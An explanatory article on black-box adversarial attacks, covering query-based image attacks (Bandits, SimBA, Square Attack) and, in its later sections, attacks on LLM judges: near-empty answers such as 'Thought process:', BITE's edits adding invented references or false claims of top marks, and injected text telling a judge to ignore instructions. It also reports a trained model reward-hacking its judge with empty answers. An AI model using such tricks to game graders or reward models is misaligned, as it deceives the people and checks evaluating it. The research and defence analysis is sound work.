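The Bandits attack uses this knowledge. It is named after "bandit" problems, in which a player learns only the result of the option they chose, as with a slot machine. The attacker keeps a running guess v of the gradient. At each step they draw a random direction u and make two queries, one with the picture moved slightly along v + δu and one along v − δu. If the first brings the classifier closer to a mistake than the second does, they shift v towards u, and otherwise away from it, by an amount that depends on the difference between the two scores. They then move the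 picture along v, project it back into the budget, and keep v for the next step.

Because nearby pixels are similar, the attacker stores only one value per colour for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels. This reduces the number of unknown values for Inception-v3 from 268,203 to about 7,500.

Ilyas and colleagues compared Bandits with NES in untargeted attacks of up to 10,000 queries each. The main test used 10,000 ImageNet images. ResNet-50 and VGG16 are two other image classifiers. The averages include only successful attacks.

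| Classifier and limit | NES failures | NES average queries | Bandits failures | Bandits average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, l-infinity | 22.2% | 1,735 | 4.6% | 1,117 |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity | 10.4% | 1,397 | 3.4% | 722 |
| VGG16, l-infinity | 10.5% | 764 | 8.4% | 370 |
| Inception-v3, l2 | 34.4% | 2,938 | 15.5% | 1,858 |
| ResNet-50, l2 | 10.1% | 2,193 | 9.7% | 993 |
| VGG16, l2 | 11.6% | 1,244 | 17.2% | 594 |

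The averages understate the improvement on Inception-v3 because Bandits also succeeded on harder pictures that NES could not solve. On the pictures that NES solved under the l-infinity limit, Bandits needed an average of 703 queries, compared with 1,735 for NES. Reusing earlier gradients without the tiles took 1,214, so both kinds of knowledge helped. However, Bandits failed more often than NES on VGG16 with the l2 limit. The researchers had tuned both attacks on Inception-v3 and used the same settings for the other classifiers.

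### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* also describes an attack on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. The researchers wanted the service to label a photograph of skiers as "dog". The service returned scores only for its top labels, and "dog" was not among them, which left no dog score to work from. So they started from a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it into the photograph of the skiers, using NES to keep the dog score high. The final picture looked like the photograph of the skiers, and no pixel value differed from it by more than a tenth of the brightness range. The service returned "dog" with a score of 91%, followed by "dog like mammal" with 87% and "snow" with 84%.

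*Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the attack on this one picture took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries. A single example proves that the attack was possible but can't establish its success rate.

*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, called this the first targeted attack on any commercial machine learning system. The 2018 version claims only the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. It cites an earlier targeted attack on Clarifai, in which 18% of the examples prepared on other models also worked on the service.

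Later attackers needed far fewer queries for an easier goal. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports an untargeted attack on Google Cloud Vision that succeeded on 91% of 100 pictures with an average of 2.9 queries. The attackers ran most of the computation on 20 models of their own. They counted any change of the top label as a success, so a change from "dog" to "dog like mammal" would have qualified.

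### What recent benchmarks still use

Of these four methods, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* tests only Bandits. With no defence, ε = 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries, Bandits succeeded on 87% of ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50, using 252 queries on average, and on 76% against a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, using 320. Square Attack, which searches without estimating a gradient, had a higher success rate against both.

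In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the best attack based purely on gradient estimation is SignHunter, which estimates only the sign of each slope. The strongest score-based attacks overall are MCG and PRGF, which combine the target's scores with information from surrogate models. The attacker owns these surrogates and can compute their gradients exactly. Those gradients only approximate the target's, but computing them requires no queries to the target.

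## How do attacks search without a gradient, and how many queries do they need?

Gradient-estimation attacks use most of their queries to estimate the gradient. An NES attacker may send the model 50 slightly altered pictures and discard them all before taking a step. An attacker can often use fewer queries by testing a change to the picture with each one and keeping the change if the margin falls. On one standard image classifier, the best attack of this kind needs an average of 74 queries per photograph, while NES needs about 1,400. Researchers disagree about whether such low counts also hold for commercial services.

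### Propose, query, keep or discard

The attacker in the earlier cat example worked this way. When the changes are random, the method is called random search, a technique from the 1960s. The attacker draws a random direction u, moves the picture a distance μ along it, and computes

h = L(x + μu) − L(x).

If h is negative, the attacker keeps the change. They already know L(x) from an earlier query, so each attempt costs one query.

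The attacker only needs to know whether the new margin is lower than the old one. Each change can be as large as the perturbation budget allows, because the attacker doesn't have to divide a tiny difference in score by a tiny step, as in finite differences. But many attempts fail. In an image with 150,528 values, a random change is nearly orthogonal to the gradient and has little effect on the margin. The attacks below differ mainly in how they choose which changes to try.

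### SimBA: one direction at a time

SimBA ("simple black-box attack") uses a fixed list of orthogonal directions. In the simplest version, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. The attacker picks an unused direction at random and adds a fixed step along it. If that doesn't help, they subtract the step instead.

In the earlier example with two inputs, the margin was 0.30 at (0.50, 0.50) and the attacker could change each input by up to 0.15. Suppose an attacker using SimBA first raises x₁ to 0.65. The margin rises to 0.60, so they try 0.35 instead, which lowers the margin to zero. Raising x₂ to 0.65 then lowers it to −0.15, and the label changes on the fourth query. Finite differences also took four queries. SimBA saves queries only when there are many inputs, because it may succeed after trying a small fraction of them, while finite differences must measure every input before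 the first move.

Because the directions are at right angles, k kept steps of length s produce a change of l2 size s√k. With steps of 0.2 and an l2 limit of 5, for example, the attacker can keep up to 625 steps. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) criticises this design because each step is small and the attacker cannot correct a poor one later, since no other direction overlaps with it.

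### SignHunter: flipping groups of signs

Under an l-infinity limit, successful attacks usually change almost every value by the full ε, either up or down. The attacker can therefore search only for the sign of each change. SignHunter starts with one set of signs and flips all of them, then each half, then each quarter, and so on down to single values. It keeps a flip whenever the margin falls.

Suppose a model has four inputs, the margin starts at 0.50, and the slopes are 3, 1, −2 and −1. The attacker doesn't know the slopes and may change each input by 0.1.

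| Query | Signs of the four changes | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + + | 0.60 | Starting point |
| 2 | − − − − | 0.40 | Keep |
| 3 | + + − − | 1.20 | Discard |
| 4 | − − + + | −0.20 | Keep; the label changes |

Finite differences would have needed five queries to measure the slopes and a sixth to use them. SignHunter was faster here because neighbouring inputs had slopes with the same sign. If the signs had alternated, it would have had to flip the inputs one by one.

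SignHunter runs the same loop as random search, although Zheng and colleagues classify it as a gradient estimator. It is much less suited to an l2 limit because it changes every value by the same amount, which is rarely the best use of the budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues left it out of their l2 comparison because it had done worse than Bandits on ImageNet.

### BruSLe: a few pixels

BruSLe works under an l0 limit, so it may change only a few pixels but can give them any colour. The hard part is choosing the pixels, because a 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 of them and there are roughly 10³¹² ways to pick 100.

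BruSLe uses a Bayesian method that starts with a rough estimate of which pixels matter most to the classifier. The attacker changes one set of pixels, swaps some of them for others, and uses each returned score to update the estimate. Later sets include more of the pixels that seemed to help.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran BruSLe on 200 ImageNet images against an undefended ResNet-50. It succeeded on all of them, averaging 425 queries when it could change 100 pixels and 160 when it could change 300. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, with a different classifier, it succeeded in 99% of cases by changing 10 pixels and needed 98 queries on average.

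### Square Attack step by step

Square Attack is also a random search, but each attempt recolours a whole square of the image. For a 224 by 224 pixel image under an l-infinity limit, it works as follows.

1. The attacker covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, they move red, green and blue up or down by the full ε, choosing the signs at random. They query the result to get a first margin.
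2. They look up the size of the next square in a fixed schedule. The first squares cover 5% of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels. The area halves after 10 attempts and again after 50, 200 and 1,000, with four more halvings later. The side is therefore 35 pixels after 10 attempts, 25 after 50, and only 3 after 8,000.
3. They place the square at a random position and choose a random sign for each of the three colours. Within the square, every value of a colour moves to the same edge of the budget.
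4. They query the new picture. If the margin has fallen, they keep the square. Otherwise they restore what was there before.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label changes or the queries run out.

With ε = 0.05, a value of 0.60 in the original photograph may become anything from 0.55 to 0.65, but Square Attack only sets it to 0.55 or 0.65. It clips values that would go past pure black or white. The attack therefore uses almost the whole perturbation budget from the first query. Later squares can also cover earlier ones, so Square Attack can correct a poor choice, unlike SimBA.

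The l2 version cannot change every value by a large amount, so it needs a different kind of update. It picks two squares, removes the existing change from one, and strengthens the change in the other by enough to keep the total size of the change at the limit.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that, given enough steps, a variant of the search will approach a point where the gradient is close to zero. The proof assumes a smooth function and no limit on the perturbation. The result doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, since the margin may still be positive at that point.

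### Why squares suit image networks

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters over the image. Each filter processes a small square of pixels at a time, such as 3 by 3. A change to the image affects a filter's output most when the change covers the whole square.

Suppose the attacker may change 36 pixels. If these form a 6 by 6 square, a 3 by 3 filter fits inside it in 16 positions. The filter fits in 14 positions in a 4 by 9 rectangle, 10 in a 3 by 12 rectangle, and none if the pixels are scattered so that they contain no full 3 by 3 block. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square always gives the most positions.

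This argument covers only the first layer, so they also tested each design choice on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05.

| Shape of each change | Signs within the shape | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
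| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Every version, even the one with scattered pixels, fooled the classifier on every picture, so the squares mainly save queries. The stripes also help. On VGG16, the median was one query, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures.

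### Query counts on an undefended classifier

Dashtbani and colleagues compared five attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images, an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. ZO-signSGD estimates the gradient and uses only the signs of the estimate. The last column, calculated from their results, counts each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures included |
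|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 1,615 | 3,361 |
| NES | 99.3% | 1,406 | 1,463 |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 428 | 466 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 314 | 314 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 74 | 74 |

Papers usually report the mean query count for successful attacks only, which can make a weak attack look efficient. ZO-signSGD seems to need only slightly more queries than NES until failures are counted. Leaving out failures can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. In an l2 test by Andriushchenko and colleagues on Inception-v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the pictures and Square Attack on only 7.1%, so the two averages covered different pictures. On the pictures where SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

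The counts also depend on the software and settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested three of the same attacks on ResNet-50 with the same limits. Their average for Square Attack, 73 queries, was almost identical to the newer test's. But they measured 129 queries for SignHunter, compared with 314 in the newer test, and 727 for Bandits, compared with 428.

Query counts also depend on the perturbation limit, so the figure of 74 queries applies only to one classifier and one type of limit. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the l-infinity limit to 0.1, Square Attack needed 20 queries on average, and Bandits overtook SignHunter, with 207 queries against 251. Under an l2 limit of 5, Square Attack took 1,264 queries and succeeded on 98.5% of images, while Bandits took 2,308 but succeeded slightly more often.

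### The BlackboxBench rankings

In BlackboxBench, Square Attack is the best random search, but it ranks below MCG and PRGF, which use surrogate models. According to Zheng and colleagues, most attacks published before 2022 improved either the success rate or the number of queries, and surrogates then let attacks improve both. Attacks that use surrogates also kept high success rates under very small perturbation budgets.

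The benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. To check whether the choice of photographs matters, Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests on five such random sets, and the ranking stayed the same. Results varied much more between individual photographs than between sets. Some photographs resisted every attack or took a great many queries, apparently because they lie far from the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes.

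The number of queries an attack needs also depends on the classifier. Zheng and colleagues measured how hard each classifier was to attack by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. For most attacks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were easier to attack than two newer classifiers, ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. ConvNeXt-T is also a convolutional network, so convolution alone doesn't explain the weakness of the older models. The researchers' explanation is that the newer models have smoother, less fragmented boundaries between classes. Many published query counts come from ResNet-50, so they probably understate the difficulty of attacking current classifiers.

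### Do the counts hold for cloud services?

In most experiments, the attacker's program passes numbers directly to a model on the same computer. A commercial service receives an image file, decodes it and resizes it before the model sees anything. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the threat to such services by ignoring these steps. A longer version of their work, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), lists three mistakes:

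- Researchers add the perturbation to the raw picture and skip the file format. Services such as Google Cloud Vision accept JPEG files, and JPEG compression can erase part of a faint pattern.
- Some attacks send impossible pictures. Bandits, for example, may use brightness values below 0 or above 255 while it estimates the gradient, and a real service would reject them.
- Some papers apply the perturbation after resizing. This assumes that the attacker knows the model's input size, and it makes the search much smaller. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has 36 million colour values, about 239 times as many as the 224 by 224 version.

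Wu and colleagues then attacked an online service with SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits, using ε = 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per picture. Square Attack succeeded less often and needed more queries than on a local model, because it had to search the full-size picture. Bandits' performance fell much further because the service shrank each picture by sampling only some of its pixels. Changes to the other pixels had no effect on the score, which made the gradient estimates unreliable. SimBA's success rate was about 5% in both settings.

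The researchers tested their own service, which ran standard versions of VGG16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on rented cloud computers. This let them isolate the effect of file formats and resizing, but the results don't give an attack success rate for services run by Google or any other company.

An attacker can also adapt to these steps. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini agree in *Preprocessors Matter!* that almost all earlier work tested the model alone and overlooked cropping, resizing and compression. They studied decision-based attacks and found that an attacker who knows which of these steps a service uses can be much more effective. Part of the drop that Wu and colleagues measured may therefore come from using attacks that were not adapted to the service.

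Their other objection is that querying a cloud service is slow. A local model can answer more than 100 queries per second, while a cloud service takes between half a second and two seconds to answer one. At that speed, an average NES attack of 1,406 queries would take between 12 and 47 minutes, while a Square Attack of 74 queries would take at most two and a half. Attackers can reduce the time by sending several queries at once. When Wu and colleagues sent 20 together to Google Cloud Vision, the average time per query fell from 447 to 56 milliseconds. Working on many pictures in parallel made their attacks about five times faster.

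Cost is hardly an obstacle to attacking a single picture either. At Clarifai's lowest 2018 price, 74 queries would have cost about 18 cents. Even if a real service required ten times as many, the total would be less than two dollars.

Attacks that use surrogate models have worked on commercial services with very few queries. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports success rates above 90% on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with two queries per picture. The untargeted attack on Google Cloud Vision in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* needed about three queries and stayed within an l-infinity limit of 12 brightness levels out of 255, about the same limit as in the laboratory tests. For a targeted attack on the same service, *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* reports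 one success after about 400 queries, compared with an estimated 20,000 for the earlier NES attack.

These results show that a low success rate for Square Attack or Bandits on a cloud service is weak evidence that the service is safe. An attacker can download similar models for free, develop most of the attack on them, and use the service's scores only to check or refine the result. The results don't refute Wu and colleagues, who tested attacks that start with no surrogate.

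### Do real attackers search like this?

Attacks that require few resources can still be rare in practice. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers outside the laboratory use simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give little priority to defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also conducted the study of cropped and blurred phishing pages that NIST describes. In one month, the detector in that study was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, most of which were simply unlike anything in its training data.

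The evidence has gaps because a company may not notice, or may not report, that someone used its scores to guide an attack. In a 2023 presentation of the paper, the researchers concluded, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated the finding for systems that detect network intrusions. It argues that outsiders normally cannot query such a system, and that blind changes, which need no queries, are easier to make.

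The title of the 2022 paper fits some attacks better than others, since Square Attack and SimBA don't compute gradients either. They guess and use the score to check each guess, which is closer to what a patient spammer might do by hand. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients in its main attack on malicious files, but it also considers a more realistic attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. For phishing pages, *Raze to the Ground* (2023) describes an attack that uses the detector's replies to choose among HTML changes that leave a page's appearance and function intact. It defeated leading research detectors with just 30 queries.

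A deployed system may be harder to search than a single detector. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on many attempts, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The final decision combines several layers and arrives with a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change affected it. In such a system, a laboratory attack would not get a clear margin from each of its 74 queries.

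Query counts also leave out the attacker's own work. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a contest to alter phishing pages so that they looked the same but escaped a detector. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of web pages. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so an attacker in a hurry might well prefer the method with more queries.

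Practitioners' accounts fall between the two positions. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that all six of the most-studied types of attack were possible against systems in use. However, researchers had often assumed that the attacker could see more than such systems usually reveal.

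## Can language models that return only a grade be manipulated?

Yes, and some attacks need no search. Several language models that check answers to mathematics problems have accepted a single colon as a correct solution. An attacker who sees the grades can also try edits one after another and keep those that raise the grade. The gain from such a search is harder to measure, because grades can vary by chance and keeping the highest can overstate the improvement.

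### How an LLM judge produces a grade

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges by how many texts they receive. A pointwise judge grades one text, a pairwise judge chooses between two, and a listwise judge ranks several. The operator's prompt sets the criteria and reply format. Ordinary software then extracts the number and may combine several runs to reduce randomness.

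A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for a bare grade, the first token of the reply is usually the grade. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, study judges that reply only yes or no, and they measure the gap between two logits:

F = z_No − z_Yes.

The judge accepts an answer when F falls below zero, so F works like an image classifier's margin, but a user who receives only the reply cannot see F. Grades from 1 to 9 reveal more, though a helpful edit may leave the grade unchanged. If the model picks tokens partly at random, the same text can get a 6 on one attempt and a 7 on the next.

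### Changing words instead of pixels

Text is made of discrete pieces, so an attacker can't estimate a gradient by changing it very slightly. They have to try whole edits and compare the grades, much as Square Attack tries changes to whole squares of an image.

A higher grade alone does not prove manipulation, because the essay may have improved. Some researchers start with a worthless answer and test whether the grading model accepts it. Others edit a reasonable answer and try to keep its meaning. They check the meaning with another language model or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means.

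### Answers that work without feedback

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report discovering by accident that answers containing no solution can fool a language model acting as a judge. They were using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a language model to solve problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, set the rewards by comparing each answer with a reference solution. In one run, the trained model stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

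The researchers then gave a range of judges ten nearly empty answers: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six opening phrases. The questions came from five datasets, and every judge's prompt included the correct answer. The table shows how often some of these judges accepted the nearly empty answers. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one of the ten on a single dataset.

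| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude did worst with a blank space, which it accepted as the answer to more than half of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition math problems. These models are all more than a year old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

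Li, Wu and Liu automated the search for such answers. They let a model continue a question with its own most probable tokens, collected strings of one to seven tokens, and kept those that pushed F below zero. This step requires access to the model's logits. An attacker can then submit the strings to other judges without any feedback.

In 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that worked, out of a collection that may contain hundreds. For Llama 3.3 70B on MATH, 99.85% of questions had a working string among the 936 tried, but the top-ranked string alone worked on only 32.7%. A student who can submit one answer and never sees the result has a chance of success closer to the lower figure. Some single strings worked much more often on other models. Qwen3-30B accepted "Okay," as the whole answer to between 50% and 87% of questions, depending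 on the dataset.

The strings worked less well when the researchers added them to a plausible wrong answer instead of replacing the answer with them. At least one string then succeeded on 58.1% of questions with Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, and on 27.5% with the small Llama 3.2 3B. For judges from the Qwen and Gemma families, the figure was 23% or less.

Li, Wu and Liu also tested a judge that returns grades from 1 to 5, a version of LMUnit with 70 billion parameters. They inserted the strings taken from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters into poor answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for such judges. The mean grade rose from 2.68 to 4.16, and the reported share of answers graded 4 or 5 rose from 37.7% to 80.9%. The most effective strings imitated the markers that separate speakers in a Llama conversation, often followed by "YES".

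The size of this effect is uncertain. The figures for the attack average the results of the best string of each length, and an attacker without feedback would not know which string was best. The percentages also don't match the test the paper describes. A test on 100 answers can only give whole percentages, but the shares for the six string lengths include 74.1%, 64.5% and 83.3%. All six equal 20 divided by the number of strings of that length, for example 20/27 and 20/31. The baseline percentages fit a sample of 53 answers. The higher mean grade suggests that the strings mislead this judge, but 80.9% may not be the share of poor answers that received a good grade.

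### Searches that follow the grade

The failed training run that Zhao and colleagues describe was a search guided by a judge's replies, although nobody intended an attack. Li, Wu and Liu reproduced the failure by training a small Qwen model on MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. In five of ten runs, the judge accepted more than 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Over 20 runs on two datasets, 88% of the wrong answers it accepted were completely empty.

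An attacker can use another language model to propose the changes. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) uses this method against automatic exam graders. The attacking model receives a batch of questions and student answers, its own earlier attempts, and the scores they earned. It has to explain those scores and write a new ending that would raise the score of every answer in the batch. It may attack the marking scheme or the question but may not answer the question.

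Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, use a more restricted search called BITE, short for "bias exploration and exploitation". The attacker starts with a reasonable answer and has eight possible edits:

- make the tone cheerful
- add a reference to an invented book
- add redundant sentences
- claim that most people agree, or that earlier evaluators gave the answer top marks
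- add an irrelevant fact
- add formatting such as bold type or headings
- turn the answer into structured data
- add an emoji

The attack then works as follows.

1. The attacker submits the original answer and records its grade. This answer is the first member of a pool that can hold three.
2. They pick an answer from the pool at random and convert it, together with the question, into an embedding x.
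3. A bandit rule chooses one of the eight edits. Like the Bandits attack on images, it learns only from the option it tries.
4. A small language model makes the edit, and the attacker submits the result to the judge.
5. The reward is the new grade minus the grade of the answer before this edit. An edit that turns a 6 into a 7 earns 1.
6. The attacker updates the rule with this reward and adds the new answer to the pool. If the pool then holds four answers, they remove the one with the lowest grade.
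7. They repeat steps 2 to 6 until they have made 25 edits.

The rule in step 3 has to balance edits that have worked against edits that the attacker has hardly tried. For each edit b it calculates

x·θ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x)

and picks the edit with the highest total. The first term is the predicted gain, based on weights θ_b that the attacker estimates from earlier rewards. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A_b records the texts on which the attacker has already tried edit b, so the bonus shrinks with every trial. The constant α sets how much the bonus counts.

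For a simplified example with invented rewards, let x always be 1 and α be 1. For each edit, A starts at 1 and grows by 1 with every trial. The predicted gain is the sum of the rewards divided by A, and the bonus is 1/√A.

| Edit | Trials so far | Predicted gain | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an emoji | One, reward +1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| Add an invented reference | None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
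| Turn into structured data | One, reward −1 | −0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The attacker tries the emoji again. If the grade does not change this time, the emoji's total falls to 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91, and the attacker tries the invented reference next.

### How far the grades rose

Yang and colleagues tested BITE on answers to questions from two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto. They compared it with PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the attack text after each reply, and with a fixed text that falsely states that the judge has already finished its task. BITE and PAIR each had 25 attempts, and the fixed text had one.

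| Judge | Mean gain with BITE | With PAIR | With the fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2.01 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.91 | 1.86 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.73 | 1.34 | 1.09 |
| o3-mini | 1.36 | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.08 |

The paper describes BITE's effect as a gain of one to two points on a 9-point scale. Its separate results for pointwise grades are higher, at 2.2 points on one benchmark and 2.4 on the other. The averages in the table may therefore include pairwise tests, which use narrower scales.

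Access to the judge's gradient gave no consistent advantage. Yang and colleagues ran JudgeDeceiver, a white-box attack, for 600 steps on three small models. It gained 1.00 point on a Llama model, against 1.48 for BITE, and 2.00 on a Qwen model, against 1.91 for BITE. On a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, JudgeDeceiver gained nothing and BITE gained 2.00. JudgeDeceiver optimises the first tokens of the reply, but this model gives its verdict only after its reasoning.

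Another test involved AI systems that review scientific papers. Yang and colleagues also tried two simpler attacks with the same number of attempts. One repeatedly asked a language model to improve the text's clarity and fluency, and the other chose among BITE's eight edits at random.

| Judge | Original grade | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
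| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |

Qwen3 had the largest gain on the chatbot questions but gained only half a point in this test, so a judge's weakness on one task does not reliably predict its weakness on another. The paper presents the result as a warning that authors could inflate the grades of their submissions. According to its appendix, however, the attack edited a review of a paper and the judge graded the edited review, so the result is not evidence that authors can raise a paper's grade by restyling the paper.

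### How much of the gain is manipulation?

Plain rewriting accounts for much of the increase, raising Gemini's grade by 1.31 points compared with 2.16 for BITE. Some of the rewrites may simply have been clearer than the originals. Random edits from BITE's list raised the grade by 1.90, so most of BITE's advantage over rewriting comes from the list, and the bandit rule added only about a quarter of a point.

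Some of these edits change more than style because they give the judge false information, such as an invented reference or a false claim about earlier evaluators. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate how well each edit preserved the meaning, from −1 to 1, adding a reference scored 0.72, while adding redundant sentences scored 1.

Chance is a more serious problem. The main measure is the highest grade any version received during the run, and any increase over the original grade counts as a success. Suppose a judge gives the same text a 6 half the time, a 5 a quarter of the time and a 7 a quarter of the time. Among 25 attempts, at least one will almost certainly get a 7, even if the edits have no effect. The original answer gets a 5 or a 6 three quarters of the time, so the attack would have a success rate of about 75% and a mean gain of one point. Yang and colleagues report a success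 rate above 65%.

A researcher could remove this effect by submitting the final answer to the same judge again and counting only the new grade. The paper's main results do not use a second grade, but the paper does compare the final answers from different attacks directly. BITE's answers did at least as well as those from random edits in 91% of comparisons, but that figure includes ties, and the mean difference was only 0.1 points.

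Other results suggest that the gain is partly real. A single rewrite cannot benefit from picking the highest of 25 grades, yet it raised the mean pointwise grade by 0.9 to 2.2 points, depending on the benchmark and type of question. This was about half of BITE's gain on the same questions. Rewording therefore does raise the judges' grades, but the exact size of BITE's additional effect is unclear.

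The edited texts often failed when Yang and colleagues submitted them to a different judge. For example, some judges gave higher grades to texts with more special characters, while others gave them lower grades. An attacker therefore usually needs grades from the target or from the same model. Hiding grades from the people being graded makes BITE much harder to use, but it does not stop a student from submitting "Thought process:".

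### A broader comparison of judges

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, a test system that covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. The paper tests whether each attack can raise the grades of deliberately poor answers, or make the judge prefer them to good reference answers.

The most effective attack needed no feedback from the judge. It combined known tricks, such as telling the judge to ignore its instructions and pretending that the task was finished. On translations, it succeeded in 94.6% of pointwise tests and 51.1% of pairwise tests. Attacks that used the judge's replies did less well in the pairwise tests, although they might have done better with more queries.

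The pointwise figure is hard to interpret because RobustJudge subtracts the change in an answer's estimated quality from the change in its grade and counts any positive result as a success. An attack therefore succeeds if its text makes a translation worse and the grade stays the same. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time on average, but the mean shift was only about 1.2 points on a 10-point scale. The pairwise figure needs to be compared with 50%, the failure rate of a judge that always chose the first text, because each pair appeared in both orders.

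Larger or newer judges were not reliably safer. The average attack success rate was lowest, at 62.3%, against JudgeLM-13B, an older model trained specifically for judging. It was 92.1% against gpt-oss-120B, a much larger reasoning model.

The judge's failure rate depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. When the attack text pretended that the task was finished, Mistral-7B failed in 37.5% of pairwise tests with one common prompt and in 96.3% with another. With a prompt that Li, Xu and colleagues had improved by changing one part at a time, it failed in 14.2%. For OpenChat-3.5, the model they had used to develop the new prompt, two of the three older prompts had lower average failure rates, although they write that the new prompt consistently outperforms the others.

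### Which defences helped?

Style control is meant to remove the effect of presentation from a grade after the judge has given it. The operator fits a regression that predicts grades from simple features, such as length, headings and bold type, and then subtracts the part of each grade that these features explain. For instance, if 100 extra words usually add 0.2 points, an answer with 200 extra words loses 0.4 points.

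Style control did almost nothing against BITE. On AlpacaEval, the original answers averaged 6.35 and the edited ones 8.55 before style control, compared with 6.39 and 8.57 after it. A more flexible version with 18 features did no better. Yang and colleagues conclude that BITE uses preferences too subtle for such features to capture. A tool for detecting prompt injections also failed, catching every ordinary injection in their test but none of the texts edited by BITE.

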